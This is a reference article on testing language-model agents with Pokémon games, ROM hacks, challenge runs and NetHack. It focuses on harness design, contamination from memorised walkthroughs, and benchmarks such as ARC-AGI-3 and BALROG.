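# Role-playing games and roguelikes as tests of general intelligence in AI agents

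## The games, the challenge rules and the agents that play them

Since about 2024, AI companies, academics and hobbyists have used role-playing games and roguelikes, two old video game genres, to test language models. The tester connects a model to the game, the model decides which buttons to press, and the tester watches how far it gets over hours or days. A long game might show things that an exam of separate questions can't, such as whether a model keeps to a plan, recovers from a mistake, or works out a rule that nobody explained to it. The main doubt about these tests is that the models' training data usually includes walkthroughs of the games.

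### What the player has to do

In a role-playing game, the player guides one or more characters through a story, and the characters grow stronger along the way. AI testers most often use Pokémon Red, which Nintendo released in 1996. The player controls a child from a small town who gets a first creature (a Pokémon) from a professor, catches more in the wild, and fights turn-based battles with a team of up to six. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight local champions, called gym leaders, and then faces the Elite Four at the end of the game.

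Pokémon Red is difficult because its decisions depend on one another, often across hours of play. Hardly any of them is difficult on its own. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the guards who block the gates of Saffron City as an example of an arbitrary dependency. To get past them, the player has to climb to the roof of a department store in a different city, buy a drink from a vending machine and give it to the thirsty guards. A newcomer finds this out by exploring. The player also has limited money and bag space, each attack has a fixed number of uses before the creature must rest, and one park has to be crossed within a set number of steps. Pokémon has no single number that a learning program can use as its score in the way it can use distance in Super Mario. Towards Data Science's *Why Can a Machine Beat Mario but not Pokemon?* contrasts the two games, noting that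 in Mario getting further to the right is always better.

The game is forgiving, though. If the whole team faints, the player wakes up at the last healing centre with less money but keeps every badge, and every opened gate stays open.

NetHack, first released in 1987, is far less forgiving. It descends from Rogue, the 1980 game that gave roguelikes their name, and has the two features that usually define the genre, generated levels and permanent death. The player must go down through dozens of dungeon levels to find an amulet and then carry it back out. The program generates most levels afresh for each game, so maps from earlier games are of little use. It also shuffles the appearance of potions and scrolls. A ruby-coloured potion that heals in one game may cause sleep in the next. Food is limited, and a character who takes too long may starve. NetHack deletes a saved game as soon as the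 player resumes it, so the player can't reload it after the character dies.

When a character dies in NetHack, the player keeps only what they have learned, such as the fact that touching a cockatrice with bare hands turns you to stone. Much of this knowledge is on the internet, so a model can still use memorized advice even though the generated levels keep it from memorizing a map.

Many newer games, which players call roguelites, also have generated runs and permanent death but make each run shorter or let the player keep some rewards between runs. Two of the proposals below use roguelites.

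### Rules and changes that players add

Fans have been making old games harder and stranger for decades, and AI testers have started to use their ROM hacks and challenge runs. A ROM hack is a fan-made modification of an existing game, named after the read-only memory chip in the original cartridge. Some hacks only change the graphics or strengthen the opponents, while others replace the story and the whole map. A challenge run doesn't change the program but adds rules that the player agrees to follow.

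The best-known challenge run in Pokémon is the nuzlocke. Gary (2025), in *The Definitive Nuzlocke Document*, traces it to Nick Franco, who drew a comic about his own challenge run of Pokémon Ruby. The name combines Nuzleaf, a Pokémon, with Locke, a character from the television series *Lost*. The player may catch only the first Pokémon met in each area, and one that faints counts as dead and may not fight again. The player must also nickname every Pokémon, which is meant to make the deaths more upsetting.

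Many players now treat a stricter "hardcore" version as the standard. Players can't use items during battle, raise a Pokémon above the level of the next major opponent's, or see which creature an opponent will send in next. If the whole team is lost, the run ends and the player starts the game again. On the hardest ROM hacks, according to Gary, players sometimes spend hours with damage calculators before a fight, working out what could happen on each turn. The underlying program may be nearly the same as in the ordinary children's game, where a defeat costs the player some pocket money.

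### One turn of a language-model agent

A language model takes in text (and, in most current models, images) and produces text. To play a game, it needs a harness, which is software that shows it the game and carries out its choices. The model and harness together are called an agent, and each decision the model makes is called a step.

Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes how an agent that Anthropic built around its model Claude plays Pokémon. The harness takes a screenshot, adds an overlay to help Claude interpret the game world, and supplies some facts read directly from the game's memory. Claude then writes a paragraph of reasoning. In one, it wrote that it had run into a wild Zubat on its way to position (24,24) and should flee to save resources. Claude then chooses a button, the harness presses it, and the cycle repeats with a new screenshot. Claude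 receives nothing between screenshots, so it doesn't see the character walk, and if the character bumps into a tree, it has to work that out from the next screenshot.

This way of playing is slow. A viewer in the forum thread *Culture War Roundup for the week of March 3, 2025* counted four separate decisions in a single escape from a Zubat, which could take a minute in all: dismiss the opening message, move the cursor right, move it down, and confirm.

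A long game fills a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, many times over. Most harnesses therefore let the model keep notes, which they show it at every step, and periodically replace the older part of the record with a summary. In *The Brave Wanderer*, the blogger qingze published full counts for a 2,000-step run in which the model updated its notes 66 times and the harness compressed the record 99 times, or about once every twenty steps. The model's parameters don't change during play, so what it has learned about a particular cave survives only if it is in the notes or the summary. Engadget reports that Claude once deleted all its notes on a cave called Mt. Moon because it wrongly concluded that it had made it through.

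Designs differ in what a step contains, which matters when comparing step counts. Ashok and colleagues allow one button press per step and have the model describe what changed on the screen afterwards. They also tried letting the model send whole sequences of presses but saw no improvement. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses real-time games, so its harness pauses the game every second for the model to supply five lists of actions, one for each fifth of a second. Two minutes of play therefore takes 120 steps.

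Roguelikes such as NetHack can draw the dungeon entirely in typed characters, with an @ for the hero and letters for monsters, but a language model can still misread the map. The forum post *Dwarf Fortress and Claude's ASCII art blindness* describes a failed attempt that began with the hope that Claude would handle text better than pixel art. Claude misread the grid in Dwarf Fortress and then in Angband, a much simpler roguelike. Models read text in chunks of several characters, so two symbols that sit one above the other on the screen may have no obvious connection in the model's input.

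### From Atari to a public stream

Researchers used games to test learning programs long before language models could play any. The famous results of the 2010s, on Atari games, Go and StarCraft, came from reinforcement learning, in which a program plays repeatedly and adjusts itself to raise its score. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) objects to the way these benchmarks measured intelligence, because the programs had millions or billions of steps of practice and a high final score is weak evidence of how quickly they could learn something new. The programs were also specialized, so the one that played StarCraft could not have played poker. NetHack entered this research in 2020, when a team released a version that learning programs could connect to, and a competition followed in 2021.

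Later work turned to Pokémon. *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports agents that learned to complete an early stretch of the game, always from the same starting position. The paper also lists the language-model attempts known at the time. One agent only fought battles, at about human level. Another, from the startup nunu.ai, reached the third badge of Pokémon Emerald with some human intervention and a separate pathfinding program.

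The idea became popular through a side project by David Hershey, who helps Anthropic's customers build agents. He took up Pokémon Red around June 2024 to see how Claude handled very long tasks. According to The Information, the older Claude 3.0 Sonnet could not get the game going, while its successor 3.5 showed what Hershey called "glimmers of hope". Anthropic began streaming Claude's game on Twitch in February 2025, the week it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An earlier stream, Twitch Plays Pokémon, had used a similar format in 2014, when more than a million people steered a single game by typing commands into a chat box.

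Dianne Na Penn, who led research for Anthropic's product team, told The Information that the company had Claude play Pokémon because multiple-choice questions can't show how a model will do on a task with a goal. Hershey told Engadget that he didn't write out a route for Claude because that would only have measured how well it follows instructions, which he already knew. Nobody had prepared Claude for Pokémon, but it knew the gym leaders' names and the order in which to fight them from the internet text it was trained on.

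Google's Gemini soon finished Pokémon Blue and OpenAI's GPT finished Red, with differing amounts of help from their harnesses. By 2026, Anthropic was featuring a Pokémon run on the launch page for its Fable 5 model. Researchers also assembled collections of games. According to OpenCV, VideoGameBench has 23 Game Boy and MS-DOS titles and keeps three of them secret to test models on games their developers could not prepare for. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* uses 25 text adventures by the 1980s publisher Infocom, and iwhalen's *Rogue-Bench* uses Rogue itself.

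Most of these games are famous, so a model may already know them from its training data. Tom's Guide's *Pokémon reveals what AI still gets wrong* reports that Pokémon video games had sold more than 489 million copies by early 2026. Players have also written many guides to them. When qingze had Fable 5 play Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, the model wrote an item's name in its notes 141 turns before the game had shown it.

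### The proposal

This reference examines the idea of testing agents on games they cannot have read about, under rules that punish careless play. An unfamiliar game prevents an agent from relying on a remembered walkthrough. Harsh rules address a separate problem, which is that a careless player can still progress through ordinary Pokémon because badges are never lost. qingze remarks that finishing such a game "would prove patience, not intelligence", since an agent with enough steps will finish it by bumping into everything.

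The challenge has no founding document. People came up with parts of it separately, several of them while watching Claude get lost in Mt. Moon. The writer of a post in *Culture War Roundup for the week of March 3, 2025* wanted an agent that sees only the screen, gets no hints about the game, and ideally has no Pokémon in its training data. The writer would accept similar results in Fire Emblem, Dragon Quest or the early Final Fantasy games as evidence of generality. Those games are also famous, so a model could pass this second test partly from memory. Elsewhere, forum readers wondered how a model would do in a blind playthrough of a newly created game.

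In *10k challenge can AI finish a game*, the programmer vjeux offers $10,000 for an AI that beats Gambonanza, a chess-like roguelite that took him about two hours to finish on a first casual attempt. The AI may use only the screen's pixels and the mouse. Its developers may prepare any program that contains nothing specific to the game, and the AI may search the internet for how to build a chess engine but not for Gambonanza strategy. It gets one run of the program. He reserves the right to switch to another game if Gambonanza's rules and strategies enter training data, a sensible provision that few formal benchmarks have.

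In *We Let an LLM Play Pokémon (roguelike) Blind*, Daniele Scasciafratte used PokéRogue, a free fan game from 2024 that strings Pokémon battles into generated runs and ends a run when the whole team has fainted. He says he chose it because no one had trained a model on its specific rules. The word "blind" overstates how unfamiliar the game was, since its creatures and attacks are ordinary Pokémon, which any model knows. Scasciafratte also gave the model more help after a four-word instruction led it to choose attacks that could not affect the opponent. He added eight points of strategy and the complete table of which types beat which. The unfamiliar part was then mostly the structure of the run, such as the full heal that comes only every ten battles.

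ROM hacks are less familiar to models than the original games. qingze used a Chinese translation of a Spanish hack, released in January 2026, in which the player joins the criminals of the original story, and called it "the only honest exam". Ashok and colleagues built a similar academic test from Pokémon Brown and Pokémon Prism, two sparsely documented hacks with new regions. They set ten milestones in each: the first Pokémon, the eight badges and the Elite Four. Both tests keep the ordinary, forgiving rules.

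A tester can also write a new game. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a dungeon with ten rooms and three keys, which its maker wrote in April 2026 to be sure no model had seen it. The hardest puzzle is a crank that turns a room two rooms away. The maker kept improving the harness over the next four months. In August an agent solved the dungeon in 76 turns, compared with 48 for perfect play, and the maker retired the test.

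Ying and colleagues argue that general intelligence should mean learning to play any game people might design for each other, about as well as a person given the same time. To produce games in large numbers, they use language models to rebuild popular phone and computer games as new variants, which takes about half an hour per game. They publish a tenth of the games and keep the rest private. But they favour games that people can understand within a few minutes, and each test lasts two minutes, so the tests lack the long-delayed consequences that make role-playing games interesting. The research group Epoch AI built its *Earthborne Rangers benchmark* on a relatively obscure card-based game that takes people two to four hours to play through.

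Fewer people have advocated nuzlockes as a test. The closest anyone came in the March 2025 thread was a half-serious remark that if general intelligence means being able to "beat the elite four deathless", the field was on course to reach it in about 2027. Someone replied that this would not be nearly enough, and that the AI should also finish Pokémon Red in under 40 hours. Gambonanza and PokéRogue combine an unfamiliar game with permanent failure, but only over the length of a roguelite run. None of these testers has yet applied nuzlocke rules to an undocumented ROM hack, where a careless fight in the third hour could still make the agent lose the game in the thirtieth.

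## Choosing a game the model has not memorised

A tester who wants a game the model doesn't know has to decide which parts should be unfamiliar. A game can have a new layout, with towns, doors and items in places the model has never read about. It can have new content, such as a different story with different characters and errands. Or it can have new rules, so that the player's actions have effects the model must discover. A game can have one of these without the others. NetHack, for example, generates a new layout for each playthrough but keeps the same monsters and rules.

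A new layout tests whether the agent can explore and keep track of where it is. New content tests whether it can follow the plot from the on-screen text, and new rules test whether it can work out causes by experiment. The table ranks a Pokémon tester's options from most to least familiar.

| Option | Layout | Content | Rules | What the model can still remember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official game | Known | Known | Known | Everything, including the route |
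| Difficulty hack | Mostly known | Stronger opponents, same story | Mostly known | The route, the plot and where most items are |
| Official game with a shuffled map | New | Known | Known | The plot and characters, but remembered directions are wrong |
| Story hack with new maps | New | New | Mostly known | The creatures, the menus, what a shop looks like |
| Newly written game | New | New | New, if the author wants | Habits from similar games |

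Difficulty hacks do little to reduce contamination, because a model that has memorised the way to the first gym can still use that knowledge when the gym leader has better Pokémon. These hacks test fighting reasonably well, but they are a poor test of whether a model can find things out for itself.

The ranking is only about unfamiliarity. A shuffled official map is less unfamiliar than a story hack, but it allows a cleaner comparison, because the tester can run the same model on the ordinary map and see how much the shuffling lowers its performance. Nobody has done this yet in the Pokémon tests described here. The closest is a pair of runs by Qingze Hu (qingze).

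### Hu's run of the official game

In July 2026 Hu set out to check Anthropic's announcement that Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone. Anthropic had published no code, step count or cost, so Hu built a harness of about 800 lines. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) documents it in full. At each step the model received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press a sequence of buttons or rewrite the notes. It had no map, coordinates or data from the game's memory. The game kept running while the model generated its response. Hu used a Chinese fan translation because that was the copy Hu owned.

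Fable 5 had its first Pokémon and first victory by step 72, where a step averaged 3.3 button presses. It beat Brock, the first gym leader, at step 1,785, when the run had cost $65.40. When Hu stopped the run at step 2,000, Fable 5 was on the next road with a team of three Pokémon.

Hu was about to publish this as a successful replication, but then read the model's reasoning from start to finish. At step 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, the model had written in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and challenge it, and that it should then walk to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop and bring it back to the professor. None of this had appeared in the game yet, and the shop clerk did not hand over the parcel until step 219.

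The model showed other signs of having memorised the game. The screen was in Chinese, but the model's notes and reasoning used the English names, including "Viridian" 304 times. On Route 3 it recognised a minor trainer by his remark about shorts and tried to recall which Pokémon he would use.

Hu had told the model not to do this, in instructions headed "CRITICAL RULE" that said to trust only the screen and its notes. Fable 5 treated its memories as guesses until the screen confirmed them, but it kept recalling them. Hu argues that no wording could have prevented this recall, since a model needs prior knowledge even to recognise that a coloured bar shows a creature's health. That seems right, and it means a tester can't make a famous game unfamiliar by instructing the model to forget it.

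As a control, Hu ran the same model and harness on Pokémon Crystal, also in Chinese. In 763 steps, with three fresh starts, it never got across Route 29, near the beginning of the game. It identified roughly what to do and which town came next, but it didn't have the step-by-step memory it had shown in FireRed. Hu concludes that how well the model plays depends on how well it remembers the game. The evidence for that is thin, because Crystal was made for an older console with coarser graphics, and the agent failed three times at the same obstacle. Still, the run suggests that a game's fame can be a poor guide to contamination, since people have written about Crystal for a quarter of a century too, and the model's memory of it was much vaguer.

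### The same model in an unfamiliar story

About a month later, Hu gave Fable 5 the hack in which the player joins the criminals, Team Rocket. The model again had 2,000 steps and only screenshots and notes. The story starts in Team Rocket's island warehouse and covers four regions. Hu estimates that a person would need at least 60 to 80 hours to finish the game. Hu then read the logs of both runs line by line.

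| | Official FireRed | Team Rocket hack |
|---|---|---|
| Where the run ended | First badge won, on Route 3 | Middle of the prologue's first mission |
| Same progress by a person | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Running time | 6 h 45 min | 8 h 43 min |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Output tokens (pieces of text the model produced) | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
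| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated screenshots | 8% | 11% |
| Updates to its notes | 68 | 66 |

The agent made about a third of the progress and cost about one and a half times as much. After losing a battle to a fellow recruit, it wrote a plan for the rematch, trained, and won. It also worked out that its Pokémon could swim on light blue water but not on dark blue. But it navigated badly. At step 456 it stood facing a red-roofed building with a Poké Ball sign, noted that it looked like a Pokémon Center (where creatures heal), and walked past. More than a thousand steps later it was sent on an errand to a chef in that Pokémon Center, but went back to the warehouse. Near the end of the run, it was still guessing in its notes which staircase might lead to the town.

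Hu thinks the weak point is turning pixels into a map. The numbers fit that explanation, since the agent kept its notes as regularly as before and repeated screenshots only slightly more often. It saw new scenes at about the usual rate but failed to connect them.

It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the missing walkthrough. Some of the rows are less reliable than others. The harness can't detect real collisions, so the "blocked" count is the number of times the word appears in the model's own writing, and the model wrote 80% more in the hack. The raw count more than tripled, but the rate roughly doubled, from about 0.5 to about 1 per thousand output tokens. The repeated-dialogue figure includes a few conversations that the model repeated on purpose. Hu also estimates that the agent finished 10% of FireRed's story and 1% of the hack's, but that tenfold gap reflects both slower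 play and a much longer game. The hours a person would need are a fairer measure, though these are also estimates, and no human newcomer played either game for comparison.

The maps also differ. FireRed opens in a village with a few houses and a straight road north, while the hack opens in a warehouse that Hu calls "far nastier". Measuring progress in human hours partly corrects for this, since mazes slow people down too, but they may slow a model down more.

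The harness may also have changed between the two runs. *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* reports that Hu rewrote the rule about notes after the FireRed run. The old rule listed what to record, and the new one left that to the model. Hu also removed the advice to keep button sequences short. Both changes were in place on 7 August, when Fable 5 played Pokémon Sapphire, another official game, and won its first badge at about step 1,110. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* credits the changes for most of the speed-up. The hack run came later. Hu says it used the same harness as the FireRed run, but doesn't say which version of the notes rule was in place.

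If the hack run used the new version of the harness, Sapphire is the better comparison. The Sapphire run cost $93.87 and produced 34% more output tokens than the FireRed run. The hack run cost about 21% more than Sapphire, compared with 54% more than FireRed, and produced about 34% more output tokens than Sapphire, compared with 80% more than FireRed. The gap in progress is wider against Sapphire, a game the model knew, because the model got further in it with the new harness than it had in FireRed.

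Each game was also run only once, and Hu warns that a repeat of the FireRed run might be much faster or slower. A threefold difference in progress is probably too large to be luck, since the model's behavior changed completely, from announcing the next event to wandering. But the true difference could easily be twofold or fivefold. Hu treats the table as a rough measure of how much memorized walkthroughs help. However, the model both lost the walkthrough and started in a harder building, and two runs can't separate those effects.

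### What a hack leaves in place

Hu labels the hack run "zero knowledge", which is too strong. A ROM hack usually keeps the original game's battle system, menus, most of the creatures and the table of which types beat which. It often keeps the graphics too, so shops and other buildings are recognisable. A model that has read a lot about Pokémon doesn't have to learn these things from scratch, even if it has read nothing about the hack.

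Places can carry over as well. The Team Rocket hack includes a warehouse that players raid late in the original FireRed. Fable 5 recalled that the original had doors with passwords and used this to reason about the new version.

Hu's favourite evidence that the agent wasn't relying on knowledge of the official games is a Sentret, a small squirrel-like Pokémon. The agent caught one and taught it Surf, the move that lets a Pokémon carry the player over water. Hu says that Sentret can't learn Surf in any official game, and takes the agent's calm acceptance of the move as proof. The premise is doubtful, since some older official games appear to allow it. Even if Hu is right about that, the incident proves little, because an agent that remembered the official rules perfectly could still try a move the menu offered and carry on when it worked.

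So a story hack mostly tests whether the agent can navigate and follow an unfamiliar plot, because the model already knows the rules of battle. That's fine for many purposes. A tester who also wants to test rule learning can make a small edit to the type table so that the model's memory misleads it. For example, water attacks could stop hurting fire Pokémon. The tester can then count how many battles the agent fights before its notes mention the change.

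### The shuffled map

Hu recognizes that the hack comparison has no proper control, and in the same article proposed using official FireRed with its geography secretly rearranged. The graphics, creatures and story would stay the same, but a model that walked north to Viridian City from memory would arrive somewhere else. Hu announced this as the next experiment in the series, but no result has appeared, and the hack article is still the newest on Hu's blog.

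Until someone does it, there are two imperfect comparisons. The hack run keeps the model the same and changes the map. *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* keeps the official game and changes the model to Kimi K3, which costs about a quarter as much per step as Fable 5. After 1,999 steps Kimi had no badge and was halfway through a forest that Fable 5 had reached by about step 700. Kimi's memory of the game was also vaguer. It included the clerk who hands over Oak's Parcel, but not whether the professor's laboratory was to the north or the south. Hu calls this "outline-level" memory, and Fable 5's "script-level". Hu leans towards the view that map memory explains the difference in progress, but Fable 5 is also the stronger model in general and would probably have played better than Kimi even with no memory of the game.

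Shuffling the map would keep both the model and the game the same, but it needs some care. Pokémon controls the player's route with obstacles that only certain items or moves can remove, so a careless rearrangement could make the game impossible to finish, or put the strongest opponents next to the starting village. Characters and signs also give directions. If the tester leaves those unchanged, the shuffled map will mislead agents that read the screen as well as agents that rely on memory.

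A simpler version would mirror the map from left to right. This keeps every maze as hard and the opponents in the same order, but reverses east and west from what the model remembers. The tester would have to swap those two words in the dialogue, and roads that run straight north would be unaffected. With five or ten runs on each version, the difference in results would be a fair estimate of how much remembering the map helps.

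### Checking for contamination

Dates are the easiest thing to check. If the model's training data ends before the game's release, the data can't include descriptions of the published game, though the model could still find them if it can search the web while it plays. The tester needs the date of the earliest public version, which is easy to get wrong. Hu dates the Team Rocket hack to January 2026, but that could be when either the Chinese translation or the Spanish original came out. The Spanish community has published descriptions of the game, and if the original is older than the translation, some of these may be old enough to be in Fable 5's training data.

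Testers also tend to claim more than the dates support. Scasciafratte's more careful claim about PokéRogue is only that no one had fine-tuned a model on the rules, that is, given an already trained model extra training on them. Ordinary training is the bigger worry, because the game's code is open source and a newer model could have been trained on the program that defines every rule.

Next, the tester can quiz the model before it sees the game. Questions about the main plot are too easy, since the model may guess the answers from the genre. Hu suggests asking about details that only a guide would contain, such as which Pokémon a certain boy on Route 3 sends out first, and giving the same quiz to several companies' models. If they all do well, the knowledge probably came from public text, but if only one does, its developer may have trained it specifically on Pokémon. Hu has not published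 results from such a quiz, but a casual example suggests how much models differ. Asked to play official FireRed, a small model from the Qwen family named the three starting Pokémon as Chikorita, Totodile and Treecko, none of which is a starter in that game. A few questions about things that don't exist are also useful, because a model that confidently describes an invented cave is guessing, and its correct answers deserve less weight.

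A good score on the quiz shows that the model knows the game, but a bad score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a picture or a name can prompt the model to recall something that a bare question did not. The clearest example comes from outside role-playing games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a check of Google's Gemini 3 on an older set of puzzles, which the model received as grids of digits. In the usual picture version, each digit stands for a colour. Gemini's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although nobody had told it the colour code or named the test, so the format alone was enough to prompt recall.

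For this reason the tester should also read the log of the run for signs that the model knows things the game has not yet shown it. Part of this can be automated. A script can list the names of places, people and items in the game, find the step at which each first appears on the screen, and search the model's notes and reasoning for earlier uses. Names are the best evidence because nobody could deduce one like "Oak's Parcel", whereas any fan of the series could predict from convention that a rival will choose the Pokémon with an advantage over the player's.

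The tester should also note what the model remembers. In Pokemon Sapphire, Fable 5 predicted a robbery in a wood before entering it, and listed the errands that would follow the first badge. It also called the game "Pokemon Ruby" throughout its notes, which did no harm because Ruby is the twin edition and has nearly the same plot. A model can remember the story well and the map only vaguely, as Kimi did. A new story would slow such a model down, but a new layout hardly would.

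The last thing to check is whether the tester's own software leaks answers. Derek James wrote his own text adventure, and before accepting that an agent had solved it, he looked for hints or solutions leaking from one part of his system to another. A harness that summarizes old runs or passes the model notes from an earlier attempt can reveal answers that were never on the internet.

### How long a new game stays new

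James's crank dungeon, described above, shows that a newly written game may not stay difficult for long. In June 2026, two months after writing it, he reported in *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* that every model he had tried, up to Claude Opus 4.8, failed the crank puzzle. The models treated the crank as if it affected the room they were in, or mistook the diagram on the wall for what they had to change. Some got through the rotating room by luck. He expected the game to remain a useful benchmark. Fable 5 then worked out the rotating room in two of three attempts but didn't finish the dungeon, and Claude Opus 5 finished it in August.

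The successful run, which James describes in *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, didn't look like recall. The agent first guessed that the crank turned the entrance hall, went to look, and dropped the idea. It then guessed that the crank opened a lock. On its way back from checking, it noticed a new passage and corrected its explanation of the crank. It also had seven failed turns with a magnifying glass and nearly left its lantern behind. James says a perfect first attempt would have made him suspicious.

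There are two reasons for some doubt. By June, James had explained on his public blog how the crank works and what the coloured marks on the diagram mean. His audit looked for leaks inside his own system and did not check whether the blog was in a newer model's training data. The wrong guesses suggest that it wasn't, or at least that the model hadn't memorised it. The harness is the more serious problem. While watching agents fail at this one dungeon, James had added a map tool, a step that forced the agent to state and revise hypotheses, and a chart of causes and effects. He made further changes the night before the success. His knowledge of the dungeon may therefore have shaped the harness, even if the dungeon was new to Opus 5. Testing the agent on a second dungeon, which James had never used while improving the harness, would show how much that matters.

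ARC-AGI-3 is a much larger attempt to keep games unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, set up a small game studio that invented 135 puzzle games on a grid of coloured squares. The games contain no words, numbers or pictures of real objects. The instructions tell a model that it is playing a game and should win, and it has to work out what counts as winning. The developers judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the studio considered it for the collection only if at least two of them finished it.

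The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden. The hidden games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, because *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two ways to prepare an agent for a test without making it more capable. A developer can tune the agent to particular games, or generate huge numbers of similar games and train on those until an unseen game of the same kind is largely familiar. The foundation believes the second happened with its earlier puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it, and cites Gemini's knowledge of the colour code as evidence. Secrecy alone doesn't prevent this, because a developer can practise the format without seeing any of the hidden games.

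When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on a scale that rewards solving levels in as few moves as people need. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's earlier reasoning between moves, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026). It usually needed fewer moves than the median person who had finished the level. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with the second kind of harness.

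These games went from almost impossible to solved in about six months. Some of the early difficulty had little to do with novelty. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model's score tripled when it could keep its reasoning and compress long histories. A low score on an unfamiliar game can therefore mean that the agent forgot what it had learned, which may also explain Fable 5's lost Pokémon Center.

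Newer models may account for the rest of the rise because they are better at learning rules from experience, or because they have had a great deal of practice at invented grid games. ARC Prize regards Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalization, and points to the compact notation the model made up to record how each game worked. But the model could have picked up that habit from practice on similar games. A game with new rules and a different format would distinguish between these explanations. A long role-playing game with altered rules would be a good candidate, because an agent can't carry much over to it from twenty-minute grid puzzles except the ability to learn.

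Long games are hard to replace, however. James wrote his dungeon alone, and a studio can keep producing short puzzles, but a hack with dozens of hours of story takes a group of fans a lot of work. A tester who finds a good one should use it sparingly. Every run on a company's hosted model sends the screens to that company, which is why the foundation calls the games it uses for such runs "semi-private" and keeps a separate set for its competition. Publishing full logs helps other researchers check the result but also puts the game into future training data. Hu has released the logs and all 2,087 frames of the Team Rocket run, so the next generation of models may be trained on the warehouse. That run covered only about 1% of the game, so a later test could begin from a saved game in one of the other regions, once the tester has checked what the Spanish players have written about that region.

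## Using NetHack and other roguelikes

NetHack generates a new dungeon for each playthrough, so a tester doesn't have to find an obscure modified version or rearrange a map. But a model still knows a great deal of written advice about the game.

### What a model can remember about NetHack

A few levels are the same or nearly the same in every game. NetHack's designers hand-designed the box-pushing puzzles in a side branch called Sokoban, and guides give move-by-move solutions to them. Other landmarks vary in location from game to game, but within known limits. The Oracle, a character who sells advice, is always on one of levels five through nine.

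Anyone can read NetHack's source code, so its rules are completely public. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) calls reading the code "practically a rite of passage" for enthusiasts. Guides also list tricks that a newcomer would be unlikely to discover. For example, most monsters avoid attacking a player who stands on the word "Elbereth" written in the dust, and an experienced enough character who dips a long sword in a fountain may get the magic sword Excalibur.

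Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) argue that *BALROG*, their collection of six game environments for testing language models, is hard to solve by memorisation because a model is unlikely to meet the same instance twice. NetHack's maps do change from game to game, but its rules don't, so a model can still memorise them. Paglieri and colleagues also found that models could answer questions about NetHack's mechanics and good strategy but didn't apply that knowledge when they played. So NetHack is a good test of whether an agent can keep applying what it has read over a very long game, but a poor test of whether it can work out rules for itself.

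### The NetHack Learning Environment and the 2021 challenge

The NetHack Learning Environment, which Küttler and colleagues released in 2020, lets a program play the real game. NetHack waits for each action, so a slow model is not at a disadvantage. After each action, the program receives a number identifying what is on each visible square, along with the latest message, the character's statistics and the inventory. It can choose from 93 actions, made up of 16 movements and 77 other commands. Many things a player does take several actions. To throw a dagger, for example, the program must give the throw command, then the dagger's inventory letter, then a direction. For language models, researchers usually add a wrapper that turns the numbers into sentences and a map made of text characters.

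In 2021 the NeurIPS machine-learning conference hosted a competition in this environment. Some entrants trained neural networks, and others wrote by hand what their bot should do in each situation. No entry won the game, so the in-game score decided the ranking. The best hand-written bots had a median score almost three times that of the best neural ones.

A few hand-written bots had won NetHack before then. *Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup as an Evaluation Domain for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) credits the first win without human intervention to a bot by a Reddit user called duke-nh. A later bot, SWAGGINZZZ, won very quickly in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers, a loophole that the developers soon closed. These bots contain their programmers' expertise, so their wins are evidence that the programmers understood NetHack. A language model also starts with other people's expertise,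 but nobody has organized it into rules for what to do in each situation.

### How BALROG measures progress

NetHack's own score goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold, identifies objects or goes deeper. A player can collect points for a long time on the upper levels, where new monsters keep arriving, without getting any closer to the amulet. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page notes that winning scores range from a few hundred thousand to several million, so even among winners the score is a poor measure of how well someone played.

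An agent can learn to score much higher without getting much deeper into the dungeon. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (September 2026), Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by rewarding it for increases in score. With basic commands, its average score rose from 22 to 203, but its average deepest level rose only from 1.08 to 1.46, so it still usually finished the game on the first floor.

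BALROG's designers replaced the score with a measure based on how human games turned out. It works as follows:

1. From a large set of human games, they recorded the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level that each player reached, and whether the player won. (Experience levels measure how strong the character has become.)
2. For each dungeon level, they worked out how often players who got that far went on to win. They did the same for each experience level. This gives two curves.
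3. They set the starting point to 0% and winning the game to 100%.
4. For an agent's run, they look up its deepest dungeon level on one curve and its highest experience level on the other, and keep the larger number.
5. They average this over several runs.

As a formula, the progress of one run is max(p_depth(d), p_experience(x)), where d and x are the highest levels reached.

The first results, from November 2024, were very low. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 1.57%, GPT-4o averaged 0.37%, and several models averaged exactly zero. Each average came from five runs, and BALROG's figures show that some reflect only one nonzero run. Gemini 1.5 Pro, playing with images, averaged 0.48% with a standard error of 0.48. With five runs, the average and the standard error can only be equal if four of the runs scored zero, so the remaining run scored about 2.4%. That was also the best single run of any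 model, and it reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. GPT-4o's standard error also equaled its average, so its 0.37% must come from a single run too.

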